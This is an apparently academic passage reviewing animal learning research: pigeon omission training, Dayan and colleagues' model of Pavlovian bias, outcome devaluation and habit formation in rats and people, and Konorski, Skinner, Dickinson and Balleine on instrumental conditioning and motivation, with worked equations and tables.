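The pigeon result is less secure than it seemed in 1969. Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, gave 12 pigeons between 17 and 27 sessions in which pecking cancelled the food. These sessions followed either brief autoshaping (14 to 16 sessions), very long autoshaping (168 to 237 sessions) or a few sessions of instrumental training. In every condition the birds almost stopped pecking, and their average rate fell to 1.3 pecks a minute. In a model that Sanabria and colleagues fitted to the decline, the final rate was close to the operant level, which is how often a pigeon pecks when pecking has no consequences.

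Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, point out that in the earlier experiment a peck turned the light off at once, so a bird could peck the lit key only once per trial. In the later experiment the light stayed on for a fixed time and the bird could peck the key repeatedly, so the two sets of figures are on different scales.

Lesaint and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the disagreement to differences between birds. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach a lever that signals food, while others, called goal-trackers, go straight to where the food will appear. If pigeons vary in the same way, the 1969 experiment may have had mostly sign-trackers and the 2006 experiment mostly goal-trackers. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results with a single computer model by changing mainly one weight.

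This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it is correct. They tuned the weights by hand and simulated both experiments with the same sequence of events, so their model could not have revealed an effect of the procedure. It would also take an unusual sample of birds for nine out of ten to persist in one laboratory when a group of twelve almost stopped in another. The difference in procedure is at least as likely a cause.

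*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* reports that pigeons were sensitive to an omission rule, though it did not stop them from pecking. Schwartz and Williams gave each bird trials with a red key, on which a peck cancelled the food, and trials with a white key, on which pecking made no difference. They matched how often food came on the two kinds of trial. Lesaint and colleagues describe later experiments by Williams and Williams in which birds that couldn't stop pecking moved their pecks to another lit key, where pecking did not cancel the food.

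We can therefore no longer safely claim that consequences cannot affect a conditioned peck. But every bird in the 2006 experiment had already learned to peck before the omission rule began. The experiment shows that the rule can eliminate pecking, but it does not explain why ten untrained birds started pecking the lit key even though doing so had never brought them food.

The response also depends on the kind of outcome signalled. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), one key colour signalled food and another signalled a shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. A reward maximiser would peck only on shock trials, but the pigeons pecked on food trials and lost the food, and did not peck on shock trials and received the shock.

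Pecks may also come in two kinds. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that a bird's first pecks were brief whatever the procedure. Rewarding some pecks and not others changed how often long pecks occurred, but not brief ones. They propose that brief pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding and that long pecks depend on their consequences. If so, a count of all pecks combines two responses that are controlled differently.

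### A bonus for the built-in action

What remains is a bias towards one action, strong in some experiments and weak in others. Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model gives that bias a size. On each trial the bird either withholds its peck (N), which brings a reward of 1, or pecks (G, for "go"), which brings 0. It learns three numbers, each by the same kind of update:

v ← v + η(r − v)

Here r is the reward on that trial and η is the learning rate. The bird updates v, the value of the lit key, on every trial. It updates qN, the Q-value of withholding, only after it withholds, and qG, the Q-value of pecking, only after it pecks.

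So far this is an ordinary learner that chooses by its advantages, qN − v and qG − v. Dayan and colleagues then give the built-in action a bonus equal to the value of the situation. A weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much the bonus counts against the advantages:

Tendency to withhold = (1 − ω)(qN − v)

Tendency to peck = (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

The −v in the two advantages still cancels when the bird compares its options. The bonus does not cancel, because only pecking receives it. The probability of withholding is therefore

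p(N) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The parameter μ sets how sharply the bird favours the stronger tendency.

After long training, qN is 1 and qG is 0. The value v is the average reward per trial, and since the bird gets 1 whenever it withholds and 0 otherwise, v equals p(N). Writing p for both gives the equilibrium:

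p = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ωp])

Take μ = 5. With ω = 0 there is no bonus, and p = σ(5), or about 0.99. With ω = 0.2 the equation becomes p = σ(4 − p), which holds at about 0.95. With ω = 0.8 it becomes p = σ(1 − 4p). Substituting p = 0.5 on the right-hand side gives 0.27, and substituting p = 0.3 gives 0.45, so the solution lies between 0.3 and 0.5, at about 0.38. The last two equations each have only one solution because the right-hand side falls as p rises.

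When ω = 2/3, the bracket is 1/3 − 2p/3, which is 0 at p = 0.5. Since σ(0) is also 0.5, the bird withholds on exactly half the trials whatever μ is. (The paper gives the learning rate as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, but η does not appear in the equilibrium.)

The same equation covers ordinary autoshaping, where food comes whether or not the bird pecks. All three learned numbers then approach 1, and p(N) = σ(−μω). Comparing the two procedures at μ = 5 shows how much the omission rule should reduce pecking.

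| ω | Trials with a peck when food is free | Trials with a peck when pecking cancels food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 5% |
| 2/3 | 97% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 62% |

A bird with a low ω pecks readily when food is free and almost stops under the omission rule, much like the pigeons in the 2006 study. A bird with a high ω pecks less under the rule but doesn't stop, like those in the 1969 study. The model can fit both results, but only because ω is free to vary. Without an independent measure of ω, neither result is a strong test of the model.

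The equation also shows why the pecking limits itself. Food that the bird earns by not pecking raises v, and a higher v pushes it to peck. The bird then loses food by pecking, which lowers v and weakens the push. Even with ω = 1, when the learned values of the actions have no influence, the bird does not peck on about 24% of trials.

The pecking is not just noise in the bird's choices. As μ grows, the bird follows its stronger tendency more strictly, which eliminates the pecking if ω is at most 1/2. If ω is above 1/2, p approaches (1 − ω)/ω, so a perfectly decisive bird with ω = 0.8 withholds on only 25% of trials, fewer than the 38% of its less decisive counterpart.

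The same bonus helps when the built-in action is also the rewarded one. Dayan and colleagues use this to explain why autoshaping can speed up instrumental training.

### A light beside the path

Dayan and colleagues wanted to show that the same competition could distort ordinary behaviour as well as behaviour under an artificial omission schedule. They simulated an agent on a grid of 8 by 12 squares with food just inside an n-shaped fence. The agent could move in four directions and had a policy for reaching the food. They then switched on a light elsewhere in the maze that had previously signalled food, which added a Pavlovian tendency to approach the light, again with weight ω.

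The agent still went to the food when ω was small, but turned round and headed for the light from almost anywhere when ω was large. At intermediate values, the outcome depended on where it started. Dayan and colleagues mapped the starting squares from which the agent would probably reach the light first, and compared the edge of this region to an event horizon.

A simplified case shows where such a boundary comes from. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with the food 5 steps to the left and the light 3 steps to the right, each worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Counting only the food, a step left is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and a step right, which adds two moves, is worth 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so left is better by 0.11. Counting only the light, right is better by 0.9³ − 0.9⁵ = 0.14. The two differences balance when (1 − ω) × 0.11 equals ω × 0.14, at an ω of about 0.45. If the light is 10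 steps away, the difference for the light drops to 0.07 and the balance point rises to about 0.63. An agent with ω = 0.5 would therefore go to the light when it is 3 steps away, but to the food when the light is 10 steps away.

In Dayan and colleagues' model, the two systems that control the agent's behavior can share all their goals and differ only in the actions they produce. An observer might still conclude that part of the agent cares about the light and another part about the food. Dayan and colleagues disagree with the economists George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, who explain failures of self-control in roughly this way, with a deliberative system that has long-term goals and an affective system that has only short-term ones.

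On this view, approach can explain why a person stops at a bakery on the way to work, without assuming a separate short-sighted self that discounts the future more steeply. Approach looks short-sighted because it can only be directed at something within reach. Dayan and colleagues don't apply this explanation to every impatient choice, since people also discount the future unevenly in abstract tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

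### What the model takes for granted

Dayan and colleagues say they had to fix many details about which there was little data. No experiment had shown that the push to peck equals v rather than some other quantity that grows with v, or that the brain combines the two influences as a weighted sum, and no one had measured ω. They expect ω to be fairly high because evolution has presumably tested the built-in responses, and they suggest that an animal might also adjust ω with experience.

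The simulated bird also starts out pecking half the time, because it has only two options and all its values start at 0. Real pigeons can do many other things and start pecking only after a number of pairings. So the model is more informative about how pecking persists than about how it emerges, although the emergence of pecking in untrained birds is the part of the evidence that the 2006 experiment does not affect.

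The agent in the maze simulation does not learn. The light is visible from everywhere and worth as much as the food. The Pavlovian system also knows the best route around the fence, and Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is rather instrumental. Pavlovian approach in real animals may be cruder. They cite Wolfgang Köhler's observation of dogs with food behind a fence. Dogs released far from the fence ran around it, while those released close to it ran straight at the food and failed to get it.

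Evidence on punishment is also limited. Food nearly always draws an animal closer, but a threat can make it withdraw, freeze or fight, so an omission schedule has no single response to penalise. Dayan and colleagues mention squirrel monkeys that bit their restraining leash more when the experimenters punished them for biting it, but they found few experiments in which classical and instrumental control conflict in this way.

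Finally, a fixed ω does not explain why the Brelands' pigs did the task well at first and then got worse. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the pigs at first planned their actions, taking into account that rooting would lose them reward, and later relied on habit, which a Pavlovian response can disrupt more easily. Dayan and colleagues did not simulate this, but they propose testing it by using brain lesions to shift the balance between planning and habit, which should change how strongly the Pavlovian response intrudes.

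## Action planning and the test of outcome devaluation

Dayan and colleagues suggested that the Brelands' pigs planned at first and later acted from habit. Watching the pigs could not confirm this, because planned and habitual behaviour can look the same. To tell them apart, psychologists change what the animal wants or what its action produces, then look for a change in behaviour.

### A belief and a desire

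Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call an instrumental action goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes an outcome and on a desire for that outcome. A rat has such a belief, which need not be conscious, if it has learned what pressing a lever leads to and this knowledge helps control its pressing.

Yin, Ostlund and Balleine listed two criteria for goal-directed action in *Reward-guided learning beyond dopamine in the nucleus accumbens* (2008). The action should change when the outcome loses its value and when the outcome no longer depends on the action. Experimenters use outcome devaluation to test the desire for the outcome, and contingency degradation to test the belief that the action produces it.

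### Spoiling the food

A devaluation experiment begins with a hungry rat that learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food unwanted, usually by letting the rat eat some and then making it ill with lithium chloride. After enough of these pairings the rat refuses the food even when it is free. Finally the lever comes back, and the experimenter counts presses while the dispenser delivers nothing. (Some experimenters reduce the rat's hunger instead. That may have no effect on pressing unless the rat has already eaten the food in the less hungry state, as Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, an effect known as incentive learning.)

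The test has to be run without pellets. If each press brought a pellet the rat now disliked, even a rat that had never expected food would soon stop, because the pellets would teach it to stop. Without them, the rat never experiences a press followed by a pellet it dislikes, so it can only combine what it learned about the lever in training with what it has since learned about the food.

However, an empty dispenser alone reduces pressing. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* that experimenters therefore compare the rats with a second group that takes the same unrewarded test but still wants the food.

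Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a stricter comparison. Hungry rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind free; the two kinds were sugar and grain. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in the other the foods alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the earned food and the control group an aversion to the free food.

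In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in the unrewarded test than the rats with an aversion to the other food. A later test with food confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference can't be due to nausea, since both groups had been ill, or to a general link between the chamber and food, since the rats had eaten both foods there. The rats had apparently learned which food came from pressing. Perez and Dickinson note that other researchers have since found devaluation effects in people and monkeys.

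### What a planner and a stored value predict

Suppose that a press brings food with probability 0.8 and that the food is worth 1 to a hungry rat. A planner, which uses model-based control, calculates the value of pressing like this:

Value of pressing = probability of food after a press × present worth of the food

Before devaluation, the value of pressing is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. When the food is spoiled, its value falls to 0, so the value of pressing becomes 0.8 × 0 = 0. The planner needs no further experience with the lever, because it still predicts that a press will bring food and only the food's value has changed.

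A model-free learner has only the stored value, 0.8. That value did not change while the experimenter was spoiling the food, because the rat did not press during that time. In the test, each unrewarded press produces a prediction error of 0 minus the stored value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls by 10% with each press, to 0.72 after one and to 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28, after ten.

The planner also learns during the test, because presses no longer bring food. If it uses the same rate of 0.1 to update its estimated probability that a press brings food, the predictions for the four cases are as follows.

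| Unrewarded presses so far | Planner, food still wanted | Planner, food spoiled | Stored value, food still wanted | Stored value, food spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The evidence of planning is therefore the gap between the rats that want the food and those that don't. A decline during the test isn't evidence, since three of the four columns show one. The gap is widest at the start, before either group has learned anything from the empty dispenser.

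Most tasks involve more than one action. Suppose the rat has to pull a chain, which always makes the lever available, and then press the lever, which brings food with probability 0.8. The planner values pulling the chain at 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 while the food is good and at 1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0 once it is spoiled, so both actions lose their value together.

With stored values, the change takes longer to spread through the chain. After training, a Q-learner's value for each action is 0.8. On the first unrewarded run, the pull leads to a lever still worth 0.8, so its error is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and its value doesn't change. The press's value then falls to 0.72. On the second run, the pull's error is 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, which lowers its value only to 0.792. After ten runs, the press is worth about 0.28 and the pull still about 0.59. The longer the chain, the more slowly the first action's value falls after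 the goal loses its worth.

Behavior in real chains doesn't quite match either calculation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that rats made ill after earning sugar in this way at first cut back only on the action nearer the reward.

### Weakening the link

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before but makes it depend less on the action. In Hammond's 1980 experiment, which Perez and Dickinson describe, the first press in any second brought food with a fixed probability. Hammond then also delivered food at the end of some seconds without a press. When food was equally likely with and without a press, the rats pressed less, although each press was as likely to bring food as before.

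If the outcome has a probability of 0.05 whether a planner presses or waits, the planner calculates the same value for both actions, 0.05 × the outcome's worth. It therefore gains nothing by pressing, however hungry it is.

Another explanation is that the rats pressed less because they were busy eating the extra food. To test this, Balleine and Dickinson (1998) varied which food came free. Their rats earned one food with a probability of 0.05 per press, and then also received free food with a probability of 0.05 in each second without a press. Rats that got the same food free pressed less than rats that got a different one, even though both groups had the same chance of free food. If the rats had cared only about how much they ate, and liked the two foods equally, this difference should not have appeared. They seem to have kept track of which food the lever produced.

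Contingency degradation alone does not show that a rat is planning, because the rat keeps receiving food while it learns the new arrangement. A Q-learner that stored separate values for pressing and waiting would eventually learn equal values for both and lose its preference for the lever, without any model of the task.

Devaluation has the opposite weakness, because it can also change Pavlovian responses, such as how often rats visit the food magazine during a tone that signals sugar, so Yin and colleagues combine the tests.

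| Kind of response | Changes when the outcome loses its value? | Changes when the signal stops predicting the outcome? | Changes when the action stops producing the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian response | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal-directed action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Habit | No | Probably not | Probably not |

They had no data for the two uncertain entries. The "no" in the first row is also less certain than it looks, because the pigeons in the 2006 experiment almost stopped pecking when pecking cancelled the food. Still, the table makes it hard to equate Pavlovian responses with habits, since a Pavlovian response can depend on the outcome's current value and a habit, by definition, does not.

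A rat that turns left in a maze to reach food may have learned to turn left, or it may be approaching a landmark that predicts food. Yin and colleagues warn that the usual controls for Pavlovian approach are hard to apply in mazes. Even requiring the rat to turn right instead doesn't distinguish these explanations, since it could learn to approach a different landmark.

### From action to habit

Adams and Dickinson's result was surprising at the time. According to Perez and Dickinson, all earlier devaluation experiments of this kind with rats had failed. The rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, as Thorndike's theory predicts.

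Perez and Dickinson trace the difference to the rule that connected presses to food. The earlier experiments used interval schedules, in which food becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of bringing food. In 1983 Dickinson and other colleagues compared the two schedules. In one comparison they matched the rats for the probability that a press would bring food, and in another for how often food arrived. In both, devaluation reduced pressing after ratio training but not after interval training.

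In 1982 Adams found that longer training on several ratio schedules could also make rats insensitive to devaluation. Psychologists call this insensitivity behavioural autonomy, and it is the basis for the idea that repetition turns actions into habits.

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that the two findings have the same cause. On his account, a rat learns what pressing produces by noticing that it gets more food when it presses more. Suppose a ratio schedule delivers one pellet for every ten presses on average. A minute with 20 presses then produces about two pellets, and a minute with 40 produces about four. If an interval schedule makes a pellet available every 30 seconds or so, the rat gets about two pellets a minute whether it presses 20 times or 40.

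On ratio schedules too, long training removes the animal's evidence that faster pressing earns more food. A practised rat might press 40 times and get about four pellets every minute. The schedule has not changed, but the rat never presses more slowly, so it never learns that it would get fewer pellets. Dickinson concluded that autonomy depends on whether the animal still experiences this correlation between pressing and reward rates, and that the amount of training matters only indirectly.

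In Dickinson's account, the habit is Thorndike's link from stimulus to response. The food is not part of that link, so devaluing the food later can't weaken the habit. The 1983 experiment suggests that this link had formed in both groups, because after devaluation the ratio-trained rats still pressed about as much as the interval-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson attribute the remaining presses to habit and the lost presses to the belief and the desire.

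Two later findings fit the idea of an experienced correlation. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with either one lever or two levers that delivered different foods. Only the rats trained with two levers stayed sensitive to devaluation, even when just one lever was present in the test. A rat that moves between levers keeps varying how much it presses each one, so it can keep learning what each brings. DeRusso and colleagues compared interval schedules after long training. Animals became insensitive when the wait for food was unpredictable, but remained sensitive when it was always the same length, a schedule on which they paused after each pellet and then sped up.

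### How reliable is overtraining?

Several laboratories have replicated Adams's effect in rats, but others have tried and failed. Perez and Dickinson cite an experiment in which rats stayed sensitive to devaluation through 20 sessions on an interval schedule. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that goal-directed control appeared to grow with training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), ten rats that got sugar solution for every fifth press still pressed less for devalued sugar after 43 sessions.

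Dickinson's account could explain these rats' behavior if they pressed unevenly enough to keep experiencing the correlation between pressing and reward. But it is too easy to offer that explanation after seeing the results. A fair test would measure the correlation from each rat's record before devaluation and use it to predict which rats will stop pressing.

Insensitivity to devaluation can also appear too early in training to be a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), devaluation had its greatest effect after a moderate amount of training, and rats tested after only two or eight sessions did not show the effect. A single test at the end of training is therefore hard to interpret, because a rat that has not yet learned which food the lever brings will look just like one that has stopped using that knowledge.

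The effect is even harder to find in people, though Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009. In their study, 16 people spent one day pressing keys to earn two kinds of snack, and 15 others spent three days. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. The people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five failures. Two experiments trained people to avoid an electric shock or a loud noise, one used a task with rewards, and two tried to replicate Tricomi's result. More training did not produce stronger habits in any of them.

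In the shock experiment, a square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to that wrist, and students could prevent the shock by pressing the matching foot pedal. A square in the centre meant that no shock was coming. One group of 36 students had six training trials, and another group of 38 had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the student that no more shocks would come there. A student who still pressed the pedal for that wrist would be showing a habit.

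Ninety-nine trials in one sitting may be too few to build a habit, particularly when an experimenter has just explained that the response is useless. That objection is weaker against the two failed attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. Two other research groups, one working at several sites, have also failed to repeat it.

Those two groups nevertheless saw habits in their data. Most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had eaten, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both groups concluded that the task forms habits so quickly that further training has no effect.

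Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many participants still wanted the snack, because they didn't have to eat it and could save it for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money instead, and devalued one outcome by making participants lose money when they earned it. Of the 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three.

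The extra training again had no effect, but this time most people stopped working for the devalued outcome. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who continued, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The data from both earlier groups showed a similar relation between weak devaluation and continued pressing.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had not planned the reanalysis, and they had wrongly predicted that all their participants would form a single goal-directed group. But their criticism is logically sound. A person who presses for a snack she still wants is acting on a goal, so researchers can't classify her as habitual until they have checked whether she still wants it. A drop in how pleasant the group finds the food on average doesn't show that she has stopped wanting it.

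Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined a version of the other standard test, contingency degradation, in which responding prevents the reward, much like the pigeons' omission schedule. This version did not detect habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

Methods that interfere with deliberate control have had more success in revealing habits. In an experiment that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, people made habitual responses when they had to answer very quickly, but the same people made goal-directed responses when they had more time. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after about an hour of training, but its first version excluded about half of the participants, and no one has yet compared its results with habits in daily life. Practice may build habits in people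 that the usual test misses, because it lets them pause to think.

### Habits without values

*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) did find that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. It used a mobile phone game so that participants could train in their ordinary surroundings. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour in the game, contrary to the usual theory, which associates it with habit.

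The usual theory equates habits with stored values, perhaps without enough evidence. When a rat keeps pressing for spoiled food, we learn that the food's present worth does not control the press, but not what does. The cause could be a stored value, such as the 0.8 in the example above, or a link that past rewards have strengthened, as Thorndike and Dickinson held.

A more radical possibility is that reward plays no direct part, and a habit grows simply because the animal repeats the action. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig put forward a model of this kind in 2019. A minimal version of the idea needs one number, the habit strength h, for each action in each situation:

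h ← h + α(a − h)

Here α is a learning rate, and a is 1 if the animal has just taken the action and 0 otherwise. The equation has the form of a prediction error, but the error concerns the animal's own behaviour and does not involve reward.

The difference shows up in the unrewarded test. Suppose the strength starts at 0.8 and α is 0.1. After ten presses, the strength has risen to 1 − 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.93, whereas the stored value has fallen to 0.28. If this rule alone controlled a rat's behavior, its tendency to press would keep growing without any reward. The rule also wouldn't explain why the rat started pressing, since it strengthens grooming just as readily. Habits of this kind therefore need a second process that responds to reward, to start the useful action and to stop it when it no longer earns reward.

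Devaluation tests can't easily distinguish between these accounts, because all of them predict that a habitual rat will begin the test by pressing for devalued food. Perez and Dickinson instead object that Miller and colleagues' model needs arbitrary assumptions to reproduce the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

A better test would vary the reward and hold the number of repetitions constant. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) partly does this. In one experiment, extensively trained rats stayed sensitive to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15 seconds. Rats generally press faster when food comes more often, so the rats on the richer schedule may also have repeated the action more, and either reward or repetition could have built the habit.

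The phone game is a problem for both accounts. The people who engaged with it most had more practice and earned more rewards than the others, but were more likely to remain goal-directed.

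## Konorski, Dickinson and Balleine on two motivational systems

A planner multiplies the probability that a lever press brings food by the food's current value, but a rat that has just eaten its fill may not know how much it now values a pellet. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed that animals have two motivational systems, with hunger affecting Pavlovian and instrumental behaviour by different routes. They drew on the work of the Polish researchers Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, who in 1928 described a form of conditioning that they thought Pavlov's laws could not explain.

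### A dog that lifts its leg for food

Konorski and Miller had two reasons for adding a second type of conditioning. First, the learned movement need not resemble the response to the outcome. A dog can learn to lift a leg for food, although lifting a leg is not part of eating. Stimulus substitution predicts only that a signal for food will produce food responses such as salivation. Second, rewards and punishments have opposite effects on an instrumental movement. A dog lifts its leg more often if food follows the movement and less often if a shock does. In classical conditioning, food and shock both produce a new response to the signal that comes before them.

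In a 1937 paper, reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, Konorski and Miller describe giving a dog a weak electric shock that made it raise its leg, and then giving it food. After a few repetitions the dog raised its leg as soon as it was in the apparatus, without waiting for the shock. The new response died out when the food stopped. This is evidence against substitution, because if the apparatus had come to stand in for the shock it regularly preceded, the response shouldn't have needed food.

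Another of their experiments is even harder to explain by stimulus substitution. The experimenter took hold of a dog's leg, struck a lever with it and then fed the dog. The dog had shown no interest in the lever, but later began to strike it by itself. No stimulus had triggered the original movement, so the lever could not have replaced one.

Pavlovian conditioning still plays a part in their explanation. At first the dog responds to the whole apparatus as a signal for food. But food comes only when the leg moves, so the apparatus alone stops producing the food response, and the feel of the movement becomes the signal instead. Pavlov's laws explain these changes, but not why the dog then starts to make the movement itself. An actor-critic could produce that last step through its prediction error. The feel of the movement has value, so going from the apparatus alone to that state gives a positive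 δ, which strengthens the movement.

### Skinner's reply

Skinner accepted that there are two types but defined them differently. In his reply in the same journal issue, also reproduced in Classics in the History of Psychology, he distinguished them only by what the food depends on. He called the conditioning Type S if the food depends on a stimulus and Type R if it depends on a response. He also introduced the terms "respondent", for behaviour that a specific stimulus triggers, and "operant", for behaviour that occurs without an observable trigger.

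Skinner assumed that a dog occasionally lifts its leg without being shocked. The shock adds to this weak tendency, and food strengthens it until the shock is no longer needed. He explained the guided paw similarly. If having its leg bent is slightly unpleasant, any movement the dog makes in the same direction brings relief, which rewards the movement step by step. He offered no evidence for either assumption. His better argument was that a single reward can be enough to strengthen a response, which leaves hardly any time for the feel of the movement to become a food signal first.

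That argument counts against Konorski and Miller's mechanism but not against their two reasons. Skinner's definition classifies procedures, which do not explain why food strengthens a movement while shock suppresses it.

Konorski and Miller also disagreed with Skinner about whether instrumental conditioning works on glands. They held that it works only on skeletal muscles, so a dog could never learn to salivate for a reward. Skinner thought experiments should settle the question, and mentioned a child who cries real tears because tears have brought candy. Sheffield's dog Vicki kept salivating even though it lost food by doing so, which fits Konorski and Miller's view better.

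### Preparing for food and eating it

In 1967 Konorski drew a further distinction, within classical conditioning, between consummatory and preparatory responses. Consummatory responses, such as licking and chewing, deal with a particular outcome and depend on its sensory details. Preparatory responses, such as approach, depend on the outcome's general emotional quality, so signals for different rewards can produce the same response. Yin and colleagues, who adopt the division, add that preparatory responses are easier to condition with long signals. This makes sense if a long signal is a reason to stay near the food tray but a poor guide to when to start chewing.

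The pigeons that "ate" one lit key and "drank" another were making consummatory responses. Stimulus substitution explains these best because they are specific to the outcome. A preparatory state is more general and is not tied to a single movement, so a signal for food could also invigorate an action the animal has learned for its consequences. Dickinson and Balleine took up this possibility.

Konorski had softened his view of the older division by 1973, when he wrote that both types of conditioning rest on the same general laws of association. On this view, the classical procedure mainly reveals a link from signal to outcome, and the instrumental procedure a link from signal to response.

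### Two routes from hunger to action

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, proposed that hunger and thirst control instrumental actions through two processes. In the Pavlovian process, the animal associates signals in its surroundings, including the sight of the chamber, with the outcome. These signals invigorate the action to the extent that the outcome suits the animal's present need, even if the animal has never had that outcome in that state.

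The instrumental process uses the value the animal has assigned to the outcome and its knowledge that the action causes the outcome. A change in hunger does not alter that value until the animal consumes the outcome in its new state and learns how much it is worth in that state, a process called incentive learning.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.2 to a full one, and an action brings a pellet with probability 0.8. The action's instrumental value is 0.8 times the pellet's worth as the rat last learned it. The Pavlovian influence, put on the same scale, is 0.8 times the pellet's worth in the rat's present state.

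| State of the rat | Instrumental value | Pavlovian influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Full, but has eaten pellets only when hungry | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Full, and has eaten pellets when full | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the middle row, the rat's Pavlovian response is up to date but its goal is not. It would keep working for a pellet that it would barely want once the pellet arrived. Because the rat fails the outcome devaluation test, an experimenter might call it habitual. But eating a few pellets on a full stomach would update an out-of-date goal, whereas a habit would remain.

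### Tasting the sugar again

Dickinson and Balleine's first tests of incentive learning used illness instead of hunger. As Balleine and colleagues recount, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session, and an injection of lithium chloride then made them ill. If the sugar becomes a signal for illness, one pairing should be enough to reduce pressing. If the rats need incentive learning, they should keep pressing until they taste the sugar again and find it unpleasant. In several experiments, pressing fell only in the rats that had tasted the sugar again.

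Robert Rescorla then obtained a different result. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and he paired one of the foods with illness a single time. The rats then performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it since.

The explanation may be that Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever and then push open a plastic flap to reach the food, while Rescorla's rats had no flap to push. The lever press was therefore the first of two actions for Dickinson and Balleine's rats, but the last action before the food for Rescorla's. Dickinson and Balleine's rats pushed the flap less as soon as the food had lost its value, without tasting it again. When Balleine and other colleagues removed the flap, a change in hunger affected lever pressing directly.

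### A chain of two actions

Balleine, Garner, Gonzalez and Dickinson (1995) tested this idea by building the two steps into the task. Hungry rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as a lever press and then a chain pull, for a food pellet. The experimenters then fed some of the rats until they were full and tested all of them without pellets. The full rats performed the second action less than the hungry rats did, but performed the first action just as often.

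Other rats first got free pellets with the lever and chain out of reach. Some ate these when hungry and others when full, and all were full in the test. Dayan reports in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the rats that had eaten the pellets when full now cut back on the first action too, while those that had eaten them when hungry did not. The extra experience made no further difference to the second action.

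The fall in the second action came without any new experience of the pellets. This rules out a learner that relies on stored values alone. A modeller could add hunger to the description of the state, but a rat trained only when hungry would have no stored values for being full. (In experiments on salt appetite, rats likewise seek a taste associated with salt the first time they lack salt.)

The first action persisted, which rules out two other simple accounts. If a full stomach just made rats sluggish, they should have performed both actions less. They should also have done so if they planned their actions and always knew the food's current value.

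Finally, free pellets reduced the first action even though the lever and chain were both absent when the rats ate them. Neither a fixed link from stimulus to response nor a stored value for the action can explain this. The rats must have used some knowledge that the first action eventually led to pellets.

In 2005, Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern as the 1995 experiment when they devalued the reward with illness instead of a full stomach. In their second experiment, 16 rats earned sugar with a two-action chain and then became ill. The next day, half of them tasted sugar again and the other half got water. In the unrewarded test, the rats that had tasted sugar performed the first action less than the others, while both groups performed the second action equally rarely. When the chain later produced sugar again, both actions declined together in both groups, so the aversion was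 about equally strong in each. The experiment was small, with eight rats per group.

### A tone that speeds up the lever

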